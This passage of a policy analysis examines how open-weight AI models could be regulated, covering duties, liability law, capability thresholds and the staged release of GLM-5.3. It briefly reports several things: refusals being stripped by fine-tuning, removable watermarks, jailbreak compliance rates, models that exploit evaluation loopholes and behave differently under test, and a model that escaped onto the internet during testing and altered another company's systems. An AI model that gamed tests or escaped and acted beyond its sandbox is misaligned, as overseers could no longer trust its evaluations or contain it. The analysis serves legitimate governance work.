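The duty on training data is about equally hard for open and closed developers, because they would carry it out before release. Harris would make them disclose what they trained on, and would ban training on personally identifiable information, material designed to generate hate, and material related to biological and chemical weapons. Harris accepts that people could put the missing knowledge back into an open model by fine-tuning it, but expects the extra work to reduce the number who manage it. Later experiments on filtering training data support this expectation for biology. The ban on personal information is much less practical. Read literally, it would forbid training on a newspaper archive, because newspapers name people.

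Giving outside researchers access is one duty that open developers can carry out better than closed ones. Harris wants vetted researchers and civil society groups to test a model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. He makes an exception for models that might produce highly dangerous weapons, which he thinks developers should not release and should show even to researchers only in a limited way. Before release, an open developer has to set up controlled access, just as a closed one does. Afterwards, researchers can download the weights, though they will find it harder to study how the public uses the model.

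### Duties that need control after release

A closed developer can use its own servers to watermark everything its model produces. An open developer can build a watermark into its software or weights, but it can't make anyone keep it. Harris describes image generators whose users could remove the watermark by deleting a single line of code. Marks trained into the weights are harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues note that people can still strip them by fine-tuning or editing the model. An open developer can therefore be required to release its model with a watermark switched on, but it can't ensure that every picture carries one. The weaker duty would still help platforms recognise AI images posted by people who have no reason to disguise them, though it would do little about professional disinformation.

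Incident reporting has a similar limit. Harris would require developers to tell a government authority about vulnerabilities and failures they learn of, and the authority would warn other developers. Anyone affected would also have to be told. An open developer can report what it hears, but it hears less than a closed developer does, and it can't contact everyone running its model because it doesn't know who they are. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as watching altered versions on public sites and studying how people abuse similar closed models. Public warnings can also help attackers. A closed developer can repair a weakness before announcing it, but when an open developer announces one, attackers may learn of it while some copies remain unrepaired.

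Know-your-customer checks, which banks use to identify their clients, would mostly fall on other companies. Harris wants them for sales of powerful AI hardware and cloud services, so a developer that sells neither would have no checks to make. The checks could make it harder for a criminal group to rent the servers it needs for a model as big as Kimi K3, but they would miss someone fine-tuning a small model on a laptop. An open developer could not meet a duty to identify everyone who uses its model, because it can check who downloads the file from its own site but not who receives later copies. Tse and colleagues therefore look to the sites that distribute models and the companies that run the models for such checks.

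The pause is the only one of the nine measures that applies to open models alone. Harris would stop all new open releases until developers met the other requirements and bad actors could no longer remove a model's safety features for much less than the cost of training a similar model. The last condition is very hard to meet. Even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have only been shown to withstand attacks far smaller than their original training. Harris would set platforms and suppliers a legal deadline to improve their defences during the pause. But a deadline can't guarantee the research breakthrough that the last condition requires, so the pause could last indefinitely.

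| Duty | Before release | After release | Harm it could avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on open releases | The developer can wait, but nobody can yet meet the condition for ending the pause | No effect on models already published | New misuse while society improves its defences |
| Registration and licensing | Yes | The developer can file forms, but losing a licence doesn't affect existing copies | Release of a model that the regulator knows to be dangerous |
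| Risk assessment and audit | Yes, with more versions to test | Testing can continue; fixes reach only those who install them | Release of a model with unnoticed dangerous abilities |
| Training-data disclosure and limits | Yes | Disclosure is still possible, but others can add the missing data | Help with weapons; leaks of personal information |
| Researcher access | Yes | Yes, and more fully than with most closed models | Faults and biases the developer missed |
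| Watermarking | The developer can build a watermark in | Never for every output | Deception by people who leave the watermark on |
| Know-your-customer checks on hardware and cloud services | Falls on the sellers | Falls on the sellers | Misuse that needs a lot of rented computing power |
| Incident reporting | The developer can set up a way to receive reports | Partly, because it learns of fewer incidents | Repeats of a known failure |
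| Liability for foreseeable misuse | The developer can take care and buy insurance | It can pay compensation but can't stop the misuse | Careless releases; uncompensated injuries |

### When equal duties amount to a ban

Harris says the "only difference" between open and closed developers is that closed ones can comply more easily. That is roughly right for registration and audits, but open developers can more easily give researchers access. Harris misses the main problem with watermarks, which is that only closed models could meet a rule that applied to every developer. Harris would shut down every AI system that lacked robust watermarking by a set deadline, and have developers and sites such as Hugging Face withdraw the open ones. Yet Harris knew of no open developer with a robust watermark that users couldn't easily disable.

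A ban on open models may still be right. It is fair to stop a carmaker from selling cars if it can't make working brakes. But the case for requiring watermarks is weaker, because brakes prevent a great many deaths and a watermark that a determined forger can remove prevents much less harm. If legislators want to ban open models, they should propose a ban and weigh what the public would lose, rather than impose a labelling rule that open-weight developers can't meet.

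Regulators can avoid much of the problem by requiring steps instead of results. Open-weight and closed developers can both test a model, document its data and switch a watermark on. Only a developer who keeps control of a model can promise what users will do with it later, and sometimes even that control isn't enough. Harris would refuse approval to any system that people could use to remove watermarks from other content. Closed chatbots can remove watermarks too, so the rule, read literally, would ban them.

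Harris proposes building public computing infrastructure where smaller groups could develop secured models. This would partly offset the loss of openness by helping competition, but it wouldn't help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

### Foreseeable misuse, negligence and intervening acts

Harris wants developers to pay for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means using a product in a way its maker didn't intend but should have expected, such as standing on the top step of a ladder. Harris would count all the risks in the article as foreseeable, from scams to biological weapons, and would include harm to society as well as to individuals. On that reading, almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable, so the phrase hardly limits what a developer might owe. It is also hard to sue over harm to society, because a court ordinarily needs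 a claimant and a measurable loss.

American law already makes people liable for negligence, which Lawfare describes as a failure to exercise due care that harms someone else. The injured person has to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

- the defendant had a duty to take care;
- the defendant breached it;
- the breach caused the injury, and the connection was close enough for the law to count;
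- the injury was real.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI developers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

One way to judge whether a developer took enough care is to compare the burden of a precaution, B, with P × L, where P is the chance of harm the precaution would remove and L is the size of the loss. Skipping the precaution is negligent if P × L is greater than B. Scholars debate this test, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, but it shows how one standard can lead to different duties.

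Suppose, to use invented numbers, that monitoring users would cost a closed developer $2 million and remove a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss (P × L) is $5 million, which is more than the cost of monitoring, so the developer should monitor them. An open developer can monitor every user only by keeping the weights private. If publishing the weights is worth $50 million to the public, the burden of keeping them private is $50 million, and the developer isn't negligent. But if keeping them private would remove a 2% chance of the same loss, P × L is $100 million and publishing is negligent. Under this test, an open developer doesn't have to monitor every user if its model is fairly safe, but is negligent to release the weights if it isn't.

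In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability largely because negligence lets courts take a model's benefits into account. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the loss just because its model taught programming well.

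A developer can also argue that someone else's wrongdoing was an intervening act, which broke the link between the developer's own conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer who blames a jailbreak would have to prove who the user was, that the user got around the safeguards, and possibly that those safeguards were good enough. An open-weight developer often couldn't prove who the user was because it has no record of its users.

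The argument is also weak if the defendant's conduct was careless precisely because it risked that kind of wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida ruling that people who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. But courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. It is unclear whether a court would treat a published model more like anthrax or a car, and the answer would probably depend on what the model could do.

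### A published model, a stranger, a host and a criminal

Suppose a company publishes an open model in 2027 after cursory testing. A stranger removes its refusals and uploads the altered copy anonymously. A host offers that copy for download, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Equipment stops working, and a patient is badly injured.

The criminal has clearly broken the law and owes the patient compensation, but that is worth little if the police can't find him or he has no money. Mackenzie Arnold also pointed out, in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, that the threat of a lawsuit won't stop people who already know they are breaking the law.

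The patient might also have a claim against the stranger, if the stranger could be identified. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) argued that in a disaster the unknown person who altered the model would be liable, that its original developer probably would not, and that this is unreasonable now that people can alter even very large models so easily. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. That could cover a business that sells altered models, but not a hobbyist who gives one away.

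An American host would probably rely on Section 230. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains that this law stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content. Courts would have to decide whether a model file is that kind of content. A host that ran the altered model on its own servers would have a weaker defence than one that only stored it, because it would be doing more than passing on a file.

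It isn't clear whether a European site where strangers share free files counts as a distributor. When an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor has a month to name one, or to name its own supplier, and becomes liable if it can't. If the upload was anonymous, the host might have nobody to name. The corresponding rule for online platforms covers only those where consumers can make contracts with traders.

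The developer is the most difficult of the four. Ramakrishnan explains that American law generally requires people to take care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including by making a crime possible, although courts sometimes make exceptions for policy reasons. The developer's cursory testing would help the patient show a breach of this duty, especially if other developers tested much more thoroughly.

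Proving that the breach caused the injury would be harder. The patient would have to show that proper tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or release it with better protection, and that this would have prevented the attack. The developer would have a good defence if the release added little marginal risk because the criminal could easily have done the same thing with another open model. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness, so this defence might not always succeed. A victim who had lost only money might face a further obstacle, because American law restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss.

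Giving a model away doesn't settle whether its developer should be liable for it. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the idea that open source deserves special treatment to an old, discredited theory that charities were immune from lawsuits. Open-source software has long escaped liability in practice, partly because its contributors are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous (Choi, 2025, *Tainted Source Code*). Those reasons hardly apply to a large company that publishes a model under its own name.

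American law also has special rules for defective products, some stricter than negligence, but they apply only to commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks releasing a model openly for commercial advantage arguably counts, while releasing one without that motive almost certainly doesn't. Courts haven't settled whether AI models are products, though a federal trial court in Florida has held that a chatbot is one.

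Under the Directive, a European patient would not have to prove that the developer was careless, as long as the developer had released the model as part of its business. The developer could argue that the model still had its refusals when released, so any defect came later. The patient could reply that a model whose refusals anyone can remove in minutes was defective from the start, because courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. If the court agreed, the criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the patient.

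Two points in the Directive could change the outcome. It treats software as a product but excludes information and "mere source code", and it isn't obvious whether a file of weights counts as software or falls under one of those exclusions. A manufacturer can also remain responsible for modifications it authorised. An open licence lets everyone modify the model, so a court might have to decide whether the company had authorised a stranger's changes in advance. Even a successful claim would cover only certain losses, mainly injury and damage to private property or data. Someone who had only lost money to a scam couldn't recover it under the Directive.

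### Proposals for who should pay

Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible for maliciously altered open models. Some American states have tried to hold developers responsible for more of what other people do with their models. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendation is not law. If Congress adopted it, the developer in the hospital case might be safe from state penalties, but it is unclear whether an ordinary negligence award would count as a penalty. The framework would also preserve states' power to enforce their general laws against AI developers.

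*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a private oversight scheme be protected from negligence and similar claims over what users do with their models, though not from other laws such as consumer protection. This could suit open developers, who can follow agreed steps before release but can't limit what users do afterwards. People harmed by a model would then depend on the overseers having set good standards, because negligence suits could no longer correct bad ones.

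*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) suggests looking first to whoever adapts an open model for a particular purpose. This makes sense for a hospital supplier that turns a general model into a diagnostic tool, because the supplier chose the purpose and can test the result, but it works badly when the adapter is anonymous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses clarifying how the law applies to people who modify models and encouraging hosts to adopt guidance for those people, which might make some of them easier to find.

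Holding the original developer liable gives people harmed by a model a defendant who can pay damages. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, because they feel freer to take risks when they don't bear the cost. But Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warns that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately.

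Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before harm occurs. This is a reason to combine a few compulsory tests with liability for skipping them or ignoring the results. An open developer can comply with such a rule without controlling every later user, and a closed developer would still have to act on the misuse it can see.

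### Labels and limits on platforms

Some of Harris's other recommendations address the places where a model's output does harm, rather than the model itself. Fake news and scams reach people through social networks and messaging services, and the companies that run those services can act without knowing which model someone used.

Harris wants platforms and phone makers to adopt Content Credentials, a system for recording where a file came from. A phone or camera attaches a digital signature to each photo it takes. If somebody changes the photo without recording the change, the signature no longer matches. Platforms can check the signature and show viewers a label with the file's history. Photographers can still prove that their photos are genuine even if people who make fakes with open models refuse to label them.

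Such labels aren't much use until most cameras and platforms support them. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 pictures, of which 950 are genuine photos and 50 are unsigned fakes. If 20% of the genuine photos carry signatures, 760 are unsigned, so only about 6% of the unsigned pictures are fake. If 90% carry signatures, only 95 genuine photos are unsigned, and about a third of the unsigned pictures are fake. A missing signature is then a reason for caution but still far from proof, and people with old phones would come under suspicion most often.

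Harris also suggests that platforms let unverified accounts post but restrict their ability to go viral, buy advertisements or contact strangers. Verification could use an identity document and a matching selfie, or less intrusive signs such as the age of the account and how its owner types. The checks needn't be perfect, because most influence campaigns and scams depend on reaching large numbers of people. The checks would slow down a scammer using an open model as much as one using ChatGPT. But they could also cause problems for people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Harris accepts that the methods must not discriminate against any group.

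Encrypted messaging services are harder to deal with because the company can't normally read what people send. Harris proposes showing Content Credentials inside the app and making the company investigate accounts that users report as abusive.

Labels do little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, since she is humiliated even if everybody knows it is fake. She needs the platform to remove it. The American Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report, according to Axios. The duty is the same whether somebody made the image with Grok or on a home computer. The law can't help with images that offenders keep to themselves or exchange on dark web forums.

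### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

To guard against biological weapons, Harris looks to the companies that make custom DNA and other potentially dangerous materials. A supplier can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Someone with harmful advice may still need physical materials to act on it, and the supplier can refuse the order whether the advice came from an open model, a jailbroken closed one or a textbook.

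Harris recommends only that government experts make every supplier aware of the best practices. Tse and colleagues list compulsory checks of DNA sequences among the measures that would make society more resilient. Compulsory checks would be more useful than advice, because a customer whom one supplier turns away could otherwise try another that doesn't check. Screening would help less against Amodei's example of a pandemic weapon made from widely available materials. Preventing that kind of attack depends much more on whether the developer tested the model before publishing it.

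## Capability thresholds and staged release

Governments can set a capability threshold for open models, a middle course between exempting them all and banning them all. They can exempt models below the threshold and require developers to test those above it or release them in stages. The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold and who judges whether a model exceeds it.

### Ways to draw the line

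Regulators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know which duties to expect. But compute is an imperfect measure of ability, since some ways of making a model capable need less of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei notes that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch, and the EU's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model.

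A cost limit has the same weakness, and it also becomes looser over time, since the same money tends to buy more computation each year. The number of parameters is the easiest figure to check for an open model, because anyone who downloads the file can count them, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten open text models most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

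Capability tests come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, but a developer gets the results only after paying to train the model. Revenue shows which developers can afford to comply, not how dangerous their models are. California and New York use it only to add duties for large companies that also meet a compute threshold.

Harris combines several of these thresholds and counts a model that crosses any one of them as higher-risk. The table applies them to GLM-5, an open model that Z.ai released in February 2026.

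| Line | Harris's limit | GLM-5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Under, at about 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Misses ability gained through distillation |
| Training cost | $100,000 | Over, at roughly $9.5 million | Changes with chip prices |
| Parameters | 10 billion | Over, at 744 billion | Small models improve |
| Tested capability | Higher scores than current models | Depends on the test | Known only after training |
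| Realistic images, audio or video | Any | Under; it produces only text | Covers one kind of harm |
| Developer revenue | None | Not applicable | A small company can build a dangerous model |

### The calculation for GLM-5

The compute figure comes from the model's technical report, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026). GLM-5 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, so it uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for any one token. The team trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, 27 trillion in the main run and the rest in a later stage that used longer texts.

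A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. For GLM-5 this gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

GLM-5's estimated training compute, excluding post-training, is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fifteenth of Harris's compute limit. Post-training would have had to add another 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half as many as all the earlier training, to take GLM-5 over the EU threshold.

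A rule also has to specify which parameters count. Using all 744 billion of GLM-5's parameters in the formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is over the EU's, California's and Harris's thresholds. The cost figure in the table is rougher still because it uses the chip price and speed assumed earlier for Harris's cost test, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 95 to change the result.

Whether GLM-5 scored "higher than current models" depends on which test a regulator picks. The *GLM-5* model card reports a score of 75.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, when the model had help managing long searches. Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 67.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Opus scored 80.9% and GLM-5 scored 77.8%. A developer that wanted to stay below this threshold could cite the SWE-bench result.

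### How many models Harris's limits catch

The size limit covers every leading open model discussed so far, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and both versions of gpt-oss. The cost limit covers most of the rest. Training a model with 10 billion parameters reaches the $100,000 limit after about 1.2 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of what GLM-5 trained on. A developer using all of GLM-5's data could train a model of only about 420 million parameters within that limit.

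The criteria would not cover some research models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which by the same arithmetic cost about $32,000 each to train. But they would cover nearly every general-purpose model a business would choose today, so they don't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

The EU's threshold can err in the other direction. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card says that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it completed 105 tasks within the two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A limit on parameters or pre-training compute would put the two models in the same class. A limit that included post-training would register a difference between them, but there is no reason to expect that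 difference to be proportional to the added danger.

It makes more sense to use compute or size as an easy way to decide who has to run tests, and to base everything else on the results. The threshold needs to be low enough to catch a model like GLM-5.3, and developers of harmless models need to be able to afford the first round of tests.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, published a risk framework written for open weights. In it, Tse and colleagues limit themselves to models at or near the frontier in some dangerous field, and want to leave the rest of the open ecosystem alone. They recommend judging a release on four dimensions:

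- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight. For an open model this could be almost anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm with it. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible, especially "bottleneck" abilities whose absence would stop an attack.
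- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues don't turn this into a formula, and they want one overall judgment instead of a separate threshold for each dimension.

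Ordinary users can download a version of a model that a professional team has already stripped of its refusals, so a developer can't treat its model as safe just because few people have the skill to modify it.

Societal resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues reasonably say that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only in countries with well-defended hospitals. A developer that judges resilience by its own country or its richest customers will underestimate the risk everywhere else.

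The judgment puts a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that other people might make, including ones with no refusals or with malicious fine-tuning. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and keeps watching for problems.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosts take precautions. The developer opens the model in stages, or limits it to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service while it evaluates the weights.
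- **Red:** the model has crossed a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release. If it discovers this after publishing, only society's other defences remain.

Tse and colleagues also scale evaluation to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One at the same level would need standardised tests, and one well below could rely on simplified tests and self-governance. This saves small developers a lot of work. But a model well below the frontier of late 2026 may be more dangerous than anything that existed a year earlier, so the lightest tier is safe only if the red lines stay fixed as the frontier advances.

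### Why an open model should meet a stricter line

Under the framework, an open model crosses a given danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This follows from applying the same limit on harm to both, though it can look like discrimination against openness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, and that a government will tolerate at most one success. A closed model's safeguards stop 95 of them. If the other five get the model's full help, the government can accept a model that lets one attempt in five succeed, because 5 × 20% = 1. If the model is open, perhaps 90 people get its full help, and the other ten lack the hardware. The government can then accept a success rate of at most about 1.1%, because 90 × 1.1% ≈ 1. The same limit on harm therefore makes the limit on ability about 18 times stricter for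 the open model.

The size of the gap depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they stopped only half the attackers, the closed model's limit would fall to 2%, close to the open one's. Tse and colleagues accept that their argument assumes effective governance inside the closed developer. They also suggest that thresholds for open models might rise if outside researchers find and report dangers faster than a single company could.

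Open and closed models therefore need different tests. A regulator can test a closed model as the company serves it, with filters and monitoring in place, but it has to test an open model for the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Ordinary tests, in which someone types requests and reads the answers, give only a lower bound on what a model can do at its worst. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the tests after any material change, including a change in post-training methods. For example, a developer that relied on its GLM-5.2 results when releasing GLM-5.3 would have missed a doubling in one dangerous skill.

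### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains that the company deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but that the doubling of its ability to exploit them was unintended. According to the model card, cyber ability grew "faster than we expected".

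Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners in controlled settings. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company said it would use the delay in releasing the open weights to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and that the most sensitive cyber functions would stay limited to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the newspaper that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay open weights. That is a real change in practice, though Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites this release as a good example.

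The Italian software company noze reported in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. The delay had lasted eleven days.

Eleven days is enough to run tests and warn some defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai claimed its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But few organisations can fix much in eleven days. Anthropic had given defenders about four months with Mythos Preview before an open model caught up.

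The delay could help even less with the safeguards. The Standard lists three kinds that Z.ai had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over when the weights are released. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, so it could keep its promise to limit sensitive functions to verified users only on services it controlled.

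The framework that Z.ai later endorsed offers staged release as a way to handle a yellow model, and allows full publication only if the risk is acceptable even for altered versions. More refusal training can't move a model from yellow to green, because the altered versions won't have that training. Only evidence about what those versions can do would justify the change. If Z.ai gathered such evidence, it didn't include it in the model card.

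Z.ai also had a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters. It was popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed its identity, and Z.ai seems to have released its weights before the larger model's. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the larger model about 94,000 times, by noze's count. Kumari reports that Anthropic later had Flash combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. A staged release of the larger model achieves little if a capable smaller one is already public.

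### What outsiders could verify

During the eleven days, people outside the chosen group could rely only on Z.ai's account of what was happening. They could check much more once the weights were public.

The benchmark scores are the easiest part to check, because the model card describes the number of tasks, the settings and the restrictions on internet access, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. Z.ai's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench includes credit for partial progress and combines the best results from three attempts at each flaw. Anthropic counted only complete attacks and found 50 in 410 attempts, or 12%. Both figures can be right, so a law that set a limit of, say, 30% on ExploitBench would also have to specify the scoring method.

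Outsiders could also test the refusals. Anthropic found that it could weaken them while the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

The safety assessment itself could not be checked, because the model card doesn't include its results, name the partners, or specify what finding would have stopped the release. The licence has a similar gap. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, but Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause also applies only to the largest hosts, which are probably the least likely to ignore abuse.

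Moonshot also took eleven days to go from launching Kimi K3 to releasing its weights, but UK AISI and CAISI published their findings before the weights were available. CAISI (2026) did not finish assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model until 22 days after its weights came out, and it published its findings on GLM-5.3 23 days after release. Moonshot emphasized safety less in its launch, yet the public learned more about K3's dangers in time to use the information.

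### Mandatory tests, tiers and an antitrust trade

Amodei would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The proposal is fair to open developers because it doesn't treat openness as grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't exempt open models from regulation either. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported White House rules, publishing them would exempt the model from government review.

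Amodei does not specify what counts as "sufficiently capable", who would run the tests, or what result would block a release. If the same score would block open and closed models, the proposal conflicts with the stricter line that Tse and colleagues recommend. The two are compatible if testers examine each model in the form that attackers could get. Amodei adds that the testing would have to be global and include China, which is much harder to achieve.

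Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it further. Most models could stay fully open. For those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, they suggest two intermediate steps. The first is to let only credentialed researchers download the model, following the example of medical data collections such as the UK Biobank. The second is a sandbox where researchers can experiment with the model without receiving the weights.

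The sandbox is more secure than the verified download, because a single leak would make a downloaded model public, but sandbox users lose the privacy of running the model themselves. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world might then never have access to them.

The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, has the opposite concern, that American companies publish too few open models. Its paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes that the leading companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The paper proposes granting this "safe harbor" in exchange for regular open releases, each after an independent risk evaluation.

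This is the only one of these proposals that gives companies a reason to open their models, and the case for it is also partly about safety. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. If American open models replaced some Chinese ones, honest businesses might get products that are harder for outsiders to abuse. Criminals would be unaffected, since they can remove the refusals from either kind of model.

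The Manhattan Institute admits that the releases would have to fit a narrow zone, strong enough to compete with Chinese models but safe enough to publish. The lag that AISI measured suggests how narrow that zone is. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, an American company that waited a year would publish something weaker than what people could already download, while one that waited three months might publish the most dangerous open model available. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, because each failed test would make the company break a promise to customers.

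### Tests can miss abilities

All these schemes depend on tests, and a test can miss an ability the model has. The testers may not try hard enough, or someone may find a better method after release. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a clean result harder to trust.

Experts assessing the same risk can also examine different kinds of AI. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences concentrated on specialised design tools and was fairly reassuring. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general-purpose language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. A threshold based on only one of these reports would have missed part of the field.

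Missing a dangerous ability in testing matters more for open models. Suppose tests catch nine dangerous models out of ten. If the tenth is closed, its developer can add a filter or withdraw it when somebody notices the problem, but if it is open, the mistake is permanent. This is a good reason to leave a margin of safety, but a weak reason to skip the tests, because without them all ten would get through. Z.ai didn't expect GLM-5.3 to be skilled at exploiting flaws, but discovered this in its own tests before releasing the weights.

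Testing has its own risks. The Muse Spark incident happened because Irregular, the independent company running the test, had set up the test environment incorrectly.

### Lines date quickly

A fixed score can become obsolete within months. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in real software. Had a government set a limit of 50% in February 2026, only one of the six models with a score in GLM-5's model card would have exceeded it, Claude Opus 4.5 at 50.6%. GLM-5 itself scored 43.2%. In the GLM-5.3 card, six months later, all eight models score above 75%. (Z.ai had removed the time limit in between, which probably accounts for some of the increase.)

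Whether the limit would then need to change depends on its purpose. If it was meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it no longer does and would need to change. If 50% marked a real danger, that danger remains however many models reach it, and the limit should rise only if defences have improved. Harris's test, whether a model scores higher than current models, would always pick out the most advanced ones. But it would let through any number of models that equalled the most dangerous one already available, and for open weights that is how marginal risk accumulates. A fixed limit that a regulator reviews every few months against the state of defences avoids this problem but takes more work.

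AI Frontiers objects that thresholds of cost or compute create a "regulatory cliff". A developer just below the line has few duties, while one just above it may face open-ended liability under standards that courts and agencies interpret very differently. A developer might therefore hold back a useful model or deliberately keep it small. Graduated duties would make the change less abrupt. A developer that crossed the first line might only have to run a standard set of tests, and would need an outside audit only if the results were worrying.

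### Who decides

Z.ai chose the tests for GLM-5.3, picked the partners and decided that the results were good enough. It also competes with Moonshot and others to have the best open model, so each week of delay put it at a disadvantage. Nothing suggests that it cheated, but no outsider could have noticed if it had.

Other developers have made similar judgments in private. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That same month DeepSeek published an updated R1, which later outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1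 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing the two models' risks.

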